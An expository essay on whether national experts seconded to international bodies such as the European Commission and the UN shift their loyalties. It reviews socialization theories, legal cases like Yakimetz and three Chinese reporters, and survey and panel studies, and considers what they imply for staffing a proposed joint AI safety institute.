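# Do national experts seconded to international organizations change their loyalties? The evidence and its bearing on joint AI safety institutes

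## Secondment, loyalty and the claim about joint AI safety institutes

Secondment is a temporary posting in which an employee works for a host organization but keeps her job at her home organization and expects to return to it. Governments second diplomats, lawyers, economists and scientists to international bodies, usually for a few months to a few years. The host gets expertise it lacks, and the home organization later gets back someone who knows how the host works. Political scientists have asked since the 1950s whether working for an international body, beside colleagues from other countries, weakens an official's loyalty to the state that sent her. Loyalty here means attachment to an organization or a state.

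The question now bears on a proposal by some authors that states set up a joint AI safety institute. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Several governments run one, though not always under that name. In a joint institute, staff from several countries would do this research under one management. One argument for it is that people who do AI safety research together in one place would form a cadre, a core of trained people who know and trust one another and could later staff a larger organization. That organization would run pooled development, in which several states build frontier AI systems in one common project.

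That claim is easier to accept for skill and acquaintance than for loyalty, since most people who spend three years in a laboratory with others gain some skill and get to know their colleagues. A pooled project would give its staff frequent chances to favour their own governments, for example over who sees a result first. If each member worked for their own government, the cadre would know each other well but still be rivals. The joint institute is still a proposal, so the evidence has to come from older institutions that borrowed their staff from states.

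### Who pays, who instructs, who promotes

Mette, an invented example, is a toxicologist at the Danish environment ministry. She goes to Brussels for three years to help the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, write limits on industrial solvents. The Commission calls her a seconded national expert. Her ministry still pays her salary, and the EU adds an allowance. Her head of unit in Brussels sets her tasks, but nobody there can promote her. Her superiors in Copenhagen will decide on her career, and after three years she will most likely return to her old post. In 2001, Trondal's *The 'Parallel Administration' of the European Commission* described these pay arrangements, the three-year limit and the usual return to the old post.

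Jarle Trondal, a Norwegian political scientist, concluded from these terms that the ministry remains the secondee's primary affiliation and the Commission a secondary one. He chose to study secondees because they come from long national careers and will return to them, which makes them the Commission staff least likely to change their loyalties. If even they develop a European loyalty, the institution must have considerable influence over the people who work in it.

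The founders of the European institutions seem to have shared the suspicion. Jean Monnet, the French official who first led the European Coal and Steel Community, wanted an independent European civil service and rejected temporary, delegated staff. The French government of the 1950s and 1960s pressed for a Commission made up entirely of such staff. Presumably both thought that seconded officials would stay loyal to their governments. In practice, as Trondal notes, the early institutions recruited mainly national officials on short-term contracts.

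### Haas and the transfer of loyalty

The expectation that loyalties would move anyway comes from Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who studied the Coal and Steel Community in its first years. Six states had put their coal and steel industries under a common executive, the High Authority. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) credited the new Community with the "power to redirect the loyalties and expectations of political actors", by which he meant party leaders, trade unionists and industrialists as well as officials. He argued that once a new centre takes decisions that matter to such people, they take their demands there and their loyalties follow. The theory that grew out of the book is called neofunctionalism.

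Trondal summarizes Haas as arguing that officials who work inside the new centre interact so intensely that they become locked in, and supranational loyalties (those directed to the common body or the common interest rather than to any one member state) come to replace national ones. Trondal explains how this might happen. An official can't attend to everything, so she decides on the basis of what reaches her desk, and in Brussels the Commission determines most of that. She works long days with colleagues from a dozen countries, who talk in a jargon that outsiders barely follow. If her home organization is in Copenhagen, it is a flight away and holds its meetings without her. Intense interaction therefore leaves her little attention for the home organization in any given week, and a long posting gives her time to make the Commission's habits her own. For this reason, Trondal expected more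 change in experts on three-year contracts than in those on one-year contracts. The Commission itself had complained that some postings were too short for the expert to adapt at all.

This story is plausible, but its simplest version, that the amount of contact drives identification with a group, has little support. In *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, a review of socialization research written for students of civil war, Jeffrey Checkel (2013) traced the idea to psychologists' laboratory experiments and judged that it had found little confirmation outside them. He noted that young people with few settled views on the matter at hand are the easiest to persuade. A mid-career ministry toxicologist is neither young nor unsettled. People also resist socialization. How long the process takes is unknown, though intense contact may make up for a short stay.

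Trondal disagreed with Haas on a different point. He expected a European loyalty to supplement the national one, not replace it. If he is right, knowing whether Mette has become attached to the Commission doesn't tell us much, because she can be attached to both it and her country. We would need to know which she puts first when she can't serve both.

### Three mechanisms, and the day she goes home

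Checkel, following older literature, defines socialization as the process of inducting people into the norms and rules of a community, with internalization as its endpoint. Contact is at most an occasion for socialization and doesn't explain why a newcomer would begin to follow the norms. Checkel's *Why Comply?* compares two competing explanations that scholars had offered, one based on coercion and material incentives and the other on social learning. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel, 2005) then uses three mechanisms, namely strategic calculation, role-playing and normative suasion. These can produce identical behaviour during a posting in Brussels, but their effects differ once the posting ends.

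If Mette is calculating strategically, she backs the common position because cooperative experts get the interesting files and a warm letter to their ministry. Those incentives change on a known date, when her secondment ends. She should then argue the Danish line from her first morning back in Copenhagen, and perhaps start leaning that way some months earlier, once she begins to think about her next post. She would keep whatever remains useful, such as her contacts and a sense of how the Commission drafts its rules. A secondee who hopes for a second posting has a reason to stay friendly for longer.

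In role-playing, which Checkel calls Type I socialization, she does what she has learned an expert in that unit does, without any such calculation and whether or not she likes the role or agrees with it. But the role belongs to the post, and she knows her role in Copenhagen far better. Her conduct should therefore change within a few weeks of her changing posts. If she attends a meeting in Brussels two years later, she may quickly return to the old role.

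Normative suasion means that somebody convinces her that a common limit on solvents is right, or more broadly that the common interest should count for more than the Danish one. She would think so even if nobody were watching. Checkel calls the result Type II socialization, in which a person accepts the group's norms as right and may even take on its interests or identity. This kind of persuasion seems to need an insulated setting away from political attention, and a secondment partly provides one by removing the official from daily business at home. Of the three mechanisms, only suasion predicts that she will change little on the day she goes home. She should still write memos in favour of the common limit, including the one that annoys her superior. In Trondal's phrase, such officials "stay native". Her colleagues in Copenhagen can persuade her too, so the change may not last, but it should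 wear off slowly.

The return home is a good test for telling suasion from the other two mechanisms, but it does little to separate calculation from role-playing, because both predict a quick reversal. Telling those two apart requires observing people when their role calls for one action and the payoff favours another. In *The Janus Face of Brussels* (2005), Jeffrey Lewis proposed some tests of this kind for member states' ambassadors to the EU. One is whether a delegate who could block a decision drops his demand because he has failed to convince the others. Another is whether delegates keep to an unwritten rule when nobody would punish them for breaking it. These tests are still open to dispute, since a shrewd delegate may give way now to protect his future reputation. In *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges* (2005), Michael Zürn and Checkel re-examined a set of studies of European institutions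 and gave each a "double interpretation", reading the same findings once as calculation and once as socialization.

The argument about a cadre depends on which mechanism is at work, and it doesn't always need the deepest one. Suppose that a pooled project opens five years after the joint institute and hires its former staff. If role-playing had governed their conduct at the institute, they would probably slip back into the role, even if they had dropped it in between. If calculation had, their conduct would depend on who pays and promotes them in the new project. Type II socialization is necessary only if the argument also requires former staff to push their own governments to pool development in the first place, or to hold to the common interest when a government pressures them.

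### Four things that studies run together

"Loyalty" in this literature covers at least four things. For Mette, a Danish toxicologist seconded to the European Commission, identity is what she considers herself to be, such as a Dane, a European or a toxicologist. Reported loyalty is how attached to the Commission she says she feels on a questionnaire. Role conception is whom she thinks her job requires her to act for, which might be her government, the Commission, or neither, if she thinks she should follow only the evidence. Conduct is what she does when interests conflict, such as whether she sends a draft to a former colleague in Copenhagen who asks for it when her unit is about to propose a limit that would close a Danish factory.

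None of the four determines the others. A person can feel wholly Danish and still refuse to send the draft because she thinks the job forbids it, much as a judge may apply a statute she dislikes. She can also tick "strongly attached to the Commission" on a survey and send the draft a month later. Surveys and interviews measure the first three fairly well. Conduct under conflict is rarer and harder to observe, since people who leak drafts don't usually tell researchers.

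Checkel (2004), in *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation*, saw little evidence of officials "going native" in EU institutions. Trondal (2005), in *Is the European Commission a hothouse for supranationalism?*, concluded that it is. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on the choice of measure. Checkel looked for a shift in preferences or identity, while Trondal asked seconded experts about their roles and found that they held several loyalties at once, to their profession and their unit as well as to the Commission and the EU. Trondal's category is also broad. In his earlier paper, he counted any identification with the EU, the Commission, one of its departments or a particular task as supranational, so a toxicologist who identified with her task but cared little about Europe could count.

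### Why a snapshot cannot show a change

Even with a perfect measure of loyalty, researchers would still face a problem of study design. The easiest way to look for socialization is to survey all staff once and compare newcomers with veterans. This gives cross-sectional data, meaning answers from different people at one time. Suppose a joint institute does this and 40 of its 100 newcomers say they would put the institute's interest before their government's, compared with 60 per cent of those who arrived three years ago. Three years in the institute would seem to have won over a fifth of the staff. The invented histories below all end with the same 60 per cent.

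| What happened to the intake of three years ago | Institute first, on arrival | Left early | Institute first, among those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people changed their minds | 40 of 100 | nobody | 60 of 100 |
| Nobody changed; most of those who put home first went home | 40 of 100 | 4 who put the institute first, 36 who put home first | 36 of 60 |
| Nobody changed; the founding intake was keener from the start | 60 of 100 | nobody | 60 of 100 |

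Only the top row contains any socialization. The middle row shows selective departure, in which people who disliked the institution left and the survey questioned only those who remained. The bottom row shows self-selection, in which people who already favour international cooperation seek international posts. This is misleading here because the founding intake included more such people than the latest one. Real institutions will combine all three, and their effects can also cancel out. If other employers hire away the most committed staff, real socialization could fail to show up in the snapshot.

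Self-selection is a practical concern for secondments. Trondal cites earlier research showing that most seconded officials had dealt with the Commission before they joined it, and that they had often told their superiors they would like three years in Brussels. Some had studied at colleges that train people for European careers, or came from families of more than one nationality. Checkel describes the same problem in decades of research on armies, where recruits who had supposedly learned military values in uniform had held them before they enlisted. He wrote in 2013 that research on European institutions was still failing to control for self-selection.

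Panel data, which record the same people's answers at several times, remove much of the ambiguity. Questioning the older intake on arrival and again three years later would distinguish the histories in the table. In the top row, 20 named individuals would change their answer. In the middle row, the 60 people who stayed would give the same answer both times, 36 of them for the institute. In the bottom row, 60 per cent would already be for the institute on arrival. *Socialisation or Selection?* used such a design on a similar question, whether joining associations makes young people more civic-minded or civic-minded young people join associations. With answers from Belgian students at the ages of 16 and 18, the researchers could separate the two effects, and they reported both.

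If a war or a trade dispute shifts opinion across Europe during those three years, the secondees' views will shift too, and in a panel that follows only secondees the change will look like an effect of the posting. Researchers therefore need to put the same questions on the same dates to colleagues who stayed in the ministry, ideally those who applied for a posting and narrowly missed it. They also have to keep questioning secondees after they leave the host, including those who leave early, because a panel that stops at the end of the posting cannot show whether secondees changed their convictions or only expressed the views their role required.

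## Staff of the United Nations and other international secretariats

The United Nations Charter of 1945 addresses divided loyalty with a rule about conduct. Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and his staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials "responsible only to the Organization". Governments undertake to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff by rules that the General Assembly sets. He must give most weight to efficiency, competence and integrity, and should also recruit from a wide range of countries. The International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987) tested a decision about a Soviet official against these articles.

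Each staff member also signs an oath to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view" and to take no instructions about their duties from any government. *Judgement No. 482*, a 1990 ruling by the UN Administrative Tribunal, which then heard disputes between the UN and its staff, reproduces the wording. A Soviet translator could keep that promise and remain a devoted communist, as long as he translated accurately and ignored requests from his embassy.

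Whether international officials could be neutral became an open dispute in 1960, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the single Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western, communist and neutral states. The next year he told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. If he was right, every official works for some side, and the only fair arrangement is for each side to send and control its own people.

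Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish Secretary-General, replied in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He granted that officials have sympathies and convictions, but argued that the Charter requires them to notice these and keep them from influencing their actions, as a judge must. If an official who respects the law and the facts still comes into conflict with a government, he said, that doesn't prove the official has taken sides.

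This is a good answer to the claim that impartiality is impossible. But judges usually have secure jobs, and self-knowledge couldn't solve the problem of a judge whose next post depended on one of the parties. Many UN officials have been in roughly that position.

### What the home government controls

Unlike the Commission in Mette's case, the UN appoints secondees itself and pays their salaries, which ought to weaken the home government's influence over them. But under a definition that the UN Administrative Tribunal adopted in 1964, a secondee has a right to return and keeps her rights to promotion and a pension at home. These rights protect her but also give her something to lose.

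Fixed terms give a government its simplest means of control over staff it lends to the UN, because it can get someone back by letting the contract run out. A fixed-term UN contract carries no expectation of renewal, and extending a secondment requires the lending government's consent. UN officials treated this as routine. In January 1984, the head of UN administration wrote to the *New York Times* that a person on loan goes home unless his government agrees otherwise.

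A government may also expect to choose a staff member's successor. In the 1980s, the UN recruited Chinese language staff through a course at the Beijing Institute of Foreign Languages, whose students agreed to serve the UN for at least five years. The Chinese Mission, China's diplomatic office at the UN, wanted staff to rotate through these posts. In August 1989, it agreed to only a short extension for three reporters and said it would recommend a replacement for each.

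Pay is harder to document. The three reporters, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, asked the Tribunal for reimbursement of money they said they had been made to hand over to the Mission from their UN salaries. They also wrote that China had repeatedly demanded their salaries and that, of six reporters hired together, it wanted to remove the three who refused. The Tribunal did not rule on the reimbursement claim because they had not first put it to the Secretary-General. These are accusations by people who were trying to keep their jobs, but the Secretary-General told them that he was already examining deductions from staff pay, and supplements to it, with member states. A supplement could also give a government influence over an official, because the government can stop paying it.

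### Yakimetz, who broke with Moscow

Vladimir Yakimetz came to the UN from the Soviet Union in 1977 on a five-year contract to check translations in the Russian service. He moved to the programme planning office in 1981. At the end of 1982, the UN extended his contract by one year, to 26 December 1983. His letter of appointment described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. His chief planned to ask for a further extension.

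On 9 February 1983, he applied for asylum in the United States. The next day he told the Soviet ambassador to the UN that he was resigning from his Soviet government posts, and told the Secretary-General that he meant to become a permanent resident of the United States. The Secretary-General soon barred him from UN premises. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1987), the American judge recorded that the ban lasted until the contract ended. The Secretary-General later said the ban was meant to avoid disruption while two member states were in dispute over the man.

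Yakimetz had excellent performance ratings and wanted to stay. He invoked a 1982 General Assembly resolution that entitled staff with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts to "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. In a letter of 21 December 1983, the UN told him that his situation differed from that of most staff because his contract was based on a secondment from his national civil service. His name therefore could not go to the board that considers such appointments. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that an extension had required Soviet consent, which the Soviets had refused. Yakimetz applied again in January 1984 and received no answer.

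Yakimetz lost at the Administrative Tribunal in June 1984. The Tribunal held in Judgement No. 333 that he had no legal expectation of further employment, that the Secretary-General was free to offer him a career post or not, and that the Secretary-General had given the matter reasonable consideration. The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (1990) prints passages that a delegate read out during the review of the case, including the Tribunal's remark that Yakimetz "must necessarily face the consequences for his actions". The Tribunal thought he had raised a question about his suitability as an international civil servant by breaking with his country. It cited a "widely held belief" that international officials should truly represent the culture of their country, and that those who cut their ties with it no longer qualify for UN employment.

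A committee of member states then voted 16 to 9, with one abstention, to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and several non-aligned states voted against.

The International Court of Justice found in 1987, by eleven votes to three, that the Tribunal had made no error of law relating to the Charter. The Court declined to retry the case, so it did not rule on whether the UN had treated Yakimetz properly. It noted that the "widely held belief" consisted of views that some delegates had expressed in 1953 and that the General Assembly never adopted. It also thought the passage was not essential to the Tribunal's decision. On Article 100, Yakimetz complained that the Secretary-General wrongly believed he needed Moscow's consent, not that he took orders from Moscow.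 The Court did not read the Tribunal as having found that the Secretary-General held this belief.

Schwebel thought the letter of 21 December settled the matter, because it gave the secondment as the reason for refusing to consider him. He also asked how the Secretary-General could be giving him every reasonable consideration for a career while barring him from the cafeteria. In Schwebel's view, the Secretary-General had effectively let a government make the decision, which Article 100 forbids. Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, objected that courts can't control an administration if they accept its word that it considered someone properly.

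The dissenters seem to have the better case on the facts. The Secretary-General himself accepted before the Tribunal that secondment did not legally bar a career appointment, so a Soviet secondee could lawfully break with his government and stay at the UN. But as the Secretary-General argued in the United Nations' *Written Comments* to the Court, Yakimetz had a right only to be considered for the post, not to receive it. The courts accepted the Secretary-General's statement that he had respected that right.

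The case is less clear evidence about loyalty. Yakimetz broke with the Soviet Union, but he asked for asylum in the United States, so he may have been drawn to that country, to the UN or simply to a life outside the Soviet Union. The judgments don't show what he believed when he arrived in 1977.

### Qiu, Zhou and Yao

The three Chinese reporters had a better outcome, but for a reason that would help few other secondees. They passed a UN examination in 1984 and received five-year contracts to produce Chinese verbatim records of meetings. Their letters of appointment said they were on secondment from their government. All three got good ratings and a promotion in 1986. In May and June 1989, their department recommended them for probationary appointments, the usual step towards a UN career.

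The personnel office didn't forward the recommendations. On 10 August, an official noted an instruction to ask China for two more years instead. The Tribunal later found that the UN had failed to explain this change. China agreed to an extension only until the end of December. From May onwards, diplomats from the Chinese Mission had also been telephoning a UN personnel director and seeking him out in conference rooms to say that staff rotation should continue, but nobody kept a record of these conversations.

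In October, the reporters asked for career appointments. Qiu and Yao said they had joined protests against the Chinese government's handling of the student demonstrations in Beijing that year, and all three feared what would happen if they returned. They also resigned, or offered to resign, from any Chinese government post they might hold. The UN turned them down and let their contracts end on 31 January 1990.

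The Secretary-General gave three main reasons. Chinese delegates were the main users of the Chinese language services and had to trust staff to report their words fairly. Political hostility among colleagues would disrupt the work. Ending the rotation could endanger the Beijing course, which the UN relied on for recruits. Because the UN depended on China for both the users of these services and the recruits to staff them, it had practical reasons to avoid a dispute over three employees.

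The UN Administrative Tribunal rejected the reasons because nobody had produced evidence for them. No delegate had complained about the reporters' work, and there had been no sign of hostility towards colleagues or of a threat to close the course. The Tribunal concluded that the men were "being tried for their imputed intentions".

The decision on their fixed-term contracts depended on whether they had been seconded. Secondment requires a written agreement on its conditions and duration, accepted by everyone involved, and a post the person can return to. The UN could not produce such an agreement. Zhou had never had a job before his training, Qiu had left his at a trading company in 1978, and the file didn't identify a post for either of them to return to. The Tribunal held that they had never been on secondment, regardless of what their letters of appointment said. The Secretary-General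 therefore should not have asked China for permission to keep them, and he acted incompatibly with Article 100 by following China's decision.

The United States had made a related argument for Yakimetz in its written statement to the International Court. It said that no valid secondment could have begun in 1977, and that even if one had, he would have ended it by giving up his right to return. In 1990, the Tribunal was finally willing to examine whether an appointment called a secondment really was one.

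But by the same reasoning, if a secondment is genuine, the Secretary-General must take the home government's decision on an extension into account. If China had drawn up proper agreements and held posts open, it would have had a lawful say over the fixed-term contracts. The Tribunal also accepted that a rotation system could be lawful and useful to both sides, as long as it rested on proper secondments and didn't rule out career appointments. A government therefore has no veto over career appointments, and the Tribunal held that the Secretary-General had been wrong to defer to China's opposition.

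It ordered the UN to give the reporters career appointments from 1 February 1990. But winning didn't guarantee that they would work for the UN again, because the Secretary-General could choose within 30 days to pay each of them three years' net base salary instead, a year more than the normal maximum.

Their letters come closer to declaring loyalty to the host than anything in the Yakimetz file. In December 1989, they wrote to the Secretary-General of "the Organization we serve and love". They were asking for their jobs and had reason to fear going home, so the phrase is weak evidence of how they felt. Their refusal to hand over their salaries, if it happened as they described, is better evidence, because it set them against their government, with serious consequences for them. Even that could have come from anger about the money or about events in Beijing, rather than from five years among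 UN colleagues.

Neither case can show how often secondees change their loyalties, because tribunals hear cases from people who break openly with a government and then lose their jobs. Their judgments don't cover a secondee who quietly came to put the UN first and went home on the agreed date, or one who passed documents to his embassy undetected for five years.

### What permanent officials say about their roles

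Researchers could learn about ordinary staff only by asking them. Peter Wolf's 1973 review of the early studies of UN staff and delegates reported mixed results. Delegates are supposed to follow instructions from their governments and staff are supposed to refuse them, so there was little reason to expect both groups to change in the same way.

*Are international bureaucracies vehicles for the common good?* (Veggeland and Trondal, 2012) draws on a larger set of 121 interviews, held in 2006 and 2007, with permanent officials of three other organizations: the European Commission, the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva and the OECD in Paris. The OECD mainly advises its member governments on economic policy. To make the interviews comparable, the researchers chose people from trade units and general secretariats in each organization and used the same interview guide. They asked whom the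 officials dealt with at work, whether nationality mattered there, which institutions they felt attached to and what roles they usually emphasized.

They found officials in all three who described a supranational role of defending the goals and rules of the whole organization. An OECD official said that colleagues who had worked there for a while no longer behaved as nationals of any country. A WTO official called the staff "guardians of the book", meaning the trade agreements. The Commission did not stand out, although it has far more power than the other two and a reputation as the most supranational.

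Veggeland and Trondal distinguished officials who had made the organization's norms their own from those who adapted to control and incentives. They also asked whether the influence came from inside or outside the organization. They found examples of each combination in the interviews.

| | Influence from outside | Influence from within |
|---|---|---|
| Official holds the norms as her own | A Commission official had thought of working for the European institutions since the age of 22 | A WTO official with more than 30 years' service said it would be "bizarre" not to feel committed |
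| Official adapts to control | A WTO official described member states reacting sharply to wording in a paper | A WTO official said that staff who took sides in public on contentious issues could face a reprimand or dismissal |

The bottom row matters because an official there can behave impartially without any change in loyalty. One OECD official said that staff have to consider themselves international civil servants because "you wouldn't last long otherwise". Pressure from governments can even encourage impartiality. At the WTO, every member state watches the secretariat for signs that it favours somebody else, so staff have a strong reason to look neutral. Yakimetz, by contrast, faced pressure from a single government that claimed a say over his job.

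The paper uses four factors to explain who adopts a supranational role: long service, earlier contact with international organizations, the size and capacity of the secretariat, and the secretariat's power and autonomy. The last two are hard to accept on this evidence, because they vary between the three organizations, while the paper reports that officials' accounts of their roles did not vary in the same way.

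Long service is a more plausible cause, and several officials said that the years had changed them, though a single round of interviews can't confirm it. The paper gives quotations but no counts, so it can't show how common any role was. Long service can also weaken loyalty. One Commission official who had arrived proud and enthusiastic said, "I have to struggle to remain faithful to Europe."

The political scientist Liesbet Hooghe has argued that international organizations are weak at socializing their staff partly because they don't control their staff's life chances. The Soviet and Chinese cases fit her argument, since those governments could decide whether someone had a job, and perhaps a safe home, to return to. Veggeland and Trondal reply that international organizations may have considerable power to shape even staff on temporary contracts. They may be right, but their interviews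 can't test this because they interviewed permanent officials.

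## Permanent officials of the European Commission

Hooghe's argument about life chances suggests that socialization should work best in an organization that controls its staff's careers. The European Commission comes closer than almost any other international body. It recruits its permanent officials through its own examinations and decides on their promotion, so an economist who joins at 28 never has to work for a government again.

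The Commission's staff rules also demand loyalty. The 2004 version required officials to act "solely with the interests of the Communities in mind", to refuse instructions from any government and to respect a "duty of loyalty to the Communities". (The Communities were the legal core of what is now the EU.) The Commission's mission is supranational too. With few exceptions, only it may draft EU laws, and the treaties require it to serve the European interest, if necessary against particular governments.

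Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, therefore called the Commission a crucial case. If an organization with these advantages couldn't shape what its staff wanted, she argued, others were unlikely to. A strong effect at the Commission would be less informative about other bodies, because a small institute with borrowed staff would have few of them.

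### Seventy-one years for one point

Hooghe questioned the most senior permanent officials: the directors-general who run the Commission's departments, their deputies, the directors below them, senior advisers and the heads of commissioners' private offices. In her first survey, which she dates to 1996, 105 of 204 officials answered. In the second, in 2002, 93 of 230 did. She combined the two into a sample of 198.

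To measure support for supranational norms, she asked officials how far they agreed that the Commission should be the government of the European Union, and that the member states should be the Union's central pillars. She reversed the scores for the second statement and averaged the two on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The officials' average was 4.6.

On other questions, the officials were clearly more European in outlook than people in their home countries. Across 13 policy areas, they favoured joint European decisions 65 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56 per cent for national elites and 53 per cent for the public. More than 40 per cent of the public, but none of the officials, described themselves in purely national terms. Yet 39 per cent of the officials said they were very attached to their country, and only 25 per cent said the same of Europe. This fits Trondal's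 expectation that a European loyalty supplements the national one.

Hooghe then looked for the source of their support using a regression, which estimates how support varies with one characteristic while holding the others constant. Each extra year in the Commission was associated with 0.014 more points on the scale. She calculated that, at that rate, an official who arrived neutral would need 71 years (1 ÷ 0.014) to reach 5, a mildly supranational position. The estimate was no larger than its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero.

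An official's home country made far more difference. Other things being equal, officials from the most centralized states scored about 3.8 and those from the most federal ones about 5.7. Hooghe's explanation is that Belgians and Germans grew up with governments that share power between levels, so one more level seems natural to them, while French and British officials grew up with centralized governments. Officials who had spent years in a national civil service were somewhat less supranational. She concluded that officials form most of their views on Europe before they join the Commission.

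Hooghe thought that officials' support for supranationalism came mostly from their upbringing and earlier work, and that self-selection raised it only a little. When she asked officials why they had joined the Commission, about a quarter spoke of European integration as an ideal, and 39 per cent mentioned building a career. Another 21 per cent cited national connections, such as a government that had asked them to apply. She also found that the officials Jacques Delors appointed to top posts were not significantly more supranational than the rest, although Delors, the Commission's president from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, had a reputation for choosing supporters of integration.

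The exception was a group of 78 who had joined before they turned 30. Among them, each additional year of service was associated with a score 0.077 points higher, so moving from 4 to 5 would take about 13 years. This is consistent with the view that people with few settled opinions are the easiest to persuade. But the group includes only people who stayed for decades and were promoted to the top, so the pattern could also arise because those who disliked the Commission's mission had left.

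Departures were common even among the most senior officials. More than half of those Hooghe interviewed around 1996 had left the Commission by September 2001. Her comparison by length of service therefore covers officials at one point in time and excludes those who had already left.

Her results on national experience also vary in strength. The effect of growing up in a federal state is solid, but the effect of years in a national civil service passes only a lenient statistical test, which a true effect of zero would pass up to 15 per cent of the time. The civil service effect is also hard to separate from the effect of service in the Commission, because an official who spent 20 years in a ministry has had 20 fewer years to work in Brussels. The model explains less than a quarter of the differences between officials.

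Hooghe expected newcomers to change faster than their senior colleagues, but they did not. In interviews, recent arrivals said they had spent their first months trying to understand how the Commission worked. One veteran said that people there formally respect the hierarchy but get things done by going around it. Newcomers can hardly absorb norms they don't yet understand. This is discouraging for short postings, since people may leave soon after learning how things are done.

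### Two directors and their national quotas

Support for a stronger Commission is only an indirect measure of loyalty under pressure. Hooghe came closer to measuring loyalty by asking separate questions about whether the Commission should be independent of national influence. In 1996, for instance, she asked whether too many officials let their nationality interfere with their professional judgment. The answers did not vary detectably with years of service in either survey.

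Career interests did make a difference in 1996. Support for independence was weaker in departments that worked mainly through soft methods such as benchmarking and peer pressure. Hooghe reasoned that officials there had career incentives to cooperate with national stakeholders. Support was also weaker among officials whose compatriots had a well-organized network in Brussels. At the time, the Commission filled its top posts partly by informal national quotas. Hooghe tells of a Danish director who hoped to become a director-general until a younger Dane with better political connections got the post reserved for Denmark. A Greek director thought he had no chance because two other Greeks already held the Greek posts. He was promoted when one of them lost his job in the scandal that brought down the whole college of commissioners in 1999.

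Even in the Commission, which has its own examinations and permanent contracts, nationality could determine how far a person rose. After 1999, the Commission rejected national quotas and gave more weight to merit. By 2002, the links between career interests and views on independence had mostly disappeared. The reforms may be the reason, but Hooghe had also changed the wording of the questions, so the earlier and later results are not strictly comparable.

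One long-serving official told her that "nobody forgets his background, his nationality", and that some colleagues pursued their country's interest almost without embarrassment. Others worked much more for the common benefit, which he thought had something to do with how long they had been there. This is one person's account, but it describes what officials did with their files, which the survey answers don't cover.

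### The same people six years apart

Hooghe's conclusion was the standard view for a decade. *'Supranationalism' in Question* (Connolly and Kassim 2016) mentions a reanalysis by Bes that added 130 senior officials surveyed in 2008 and also found that national background and political ideology best predicted officials' views. All of these studies compared different people. Researchers who could follow the same officials over time later responded to this work.

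*Do International Institutions Matter?* (Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues, 2019) used two surveys of the Commission's administrators, the grade that does most of its policy work. The first, in autumn 2008, had 1,901 respondents, and the second, in spring 2014, had 2,209. Because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers identified people who had answered both by looking for respondents who gave the same sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry each time, and whose ages fitted. They found 165, about 9 per cent of the first sample. No one matched more than one person, so each pair was probably one official.

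They measured the outcome with almost the same two statements as Hooghe, one about the College of Commissioners becoming the EU's government and one about the member states as its central players. They averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for a stronger Commission.

Most officials' answers changed little between the surveys. The average official in the study had joined in 1997, about 11 years before the first survey. If the Commission changes people mainly in their first years, the surveys came too late to detect it. The researchers therefore looked at a reorganization that might have interrupted this process.

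In 2010 and 2011, the Commission split three departments in two: energy and transport, environment and climate, and justice and home affairs. It also regrouped its staff for development and for relations with neighbouring countries. The political leadership made these changes with little input from the staff, many of whom saw the splits as hostile. Murdoch and colleagues reasoned that officials absorb an organization's values by working in stable surroundings with familiar colleagues. If so, officials whose departments stayed intact should have kept moving closer to the Commission's view, while those in the reorganized departments should have stopped moving closer or moved away.

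They tested this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 W_t + \beta_2 C_i + \beta_3 (W_t \times C_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the score of official $i$ in survey $t$. $\alpha_i$ is each official's own starting level, which includes everything about her that stays the same, such as her nationality or how European she felt on arrival. $W_t$ is 0 in 2008 and 1 in 2014, so $\beta_1$ is the average change among officials whose departments stayed intact. $C_i$ is 1 for an official whose department the Commission reorganized and 0 for everyone else. Because $C_i$ never varies for an official, $\alpha_i$ already includes it and $\beta_2$ drops out. $\beta_3$ is the extra change associated with a reorganization, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the score that the model doesn't explain.

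Officials in intact departments moved up by 0.161 points, so $\beta_1$ = 0.161. Officials in reorganized departments moved down by 0.163. The difference between the two changes is $\beta_3$ = −0.163 − 0.161 = −0.324. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.906, so the difference was about 35 per cent of a standard deviation.

These changes are small. Moving one step on one of the two statements changes a person's score by half a point. The average would therefore rise by 0.161 if about 32 in every 100 officials moved one step towards the Commission on one statement and the rest did not change their answers. The fall in the reorganized departments is about the same size.

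The researchers repeated the calculation for women and men, for people who joined the Commission by the age of 30 and those who joined later, and for departments where senior managers, such as the director-general, changed through regular rotation. The last column below gives a rough 95 per cent range for each gap, calculated from the published t-values.

| Group and event | Change without the event | Change with it | Gap | Approximate range |
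|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, reorganization | +0.161 | −0.163 | −0.324 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Women, reorganization | +0.229 | −0.393 | −0.622 | −1.24 to 0.00 |
| Men, reorganization | +0.143 | −0.052 | −0.195 | −0.52 to +0.13 |
| Entered after 30, reorganization | +0.178 | −0.231 | −0.408 | −0.77 to −0.05 |
| Entered at 30 or younger, reorganization | +0.128 | −0.059 | −0.187 | −0.68 to +0.30 |
| All, new leader | +0.144 | +0.044 | −0.100 | −0.41 to +0.21 |

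A change of leader had no significant effect in any group. The researchers attribute this to the Commission's rule that senior managers must rotate, which leads staff to expect such changes. The head of unit also affects most officials' working day far more than a director-general several levels up, and the study did not look at changes of head of unit.

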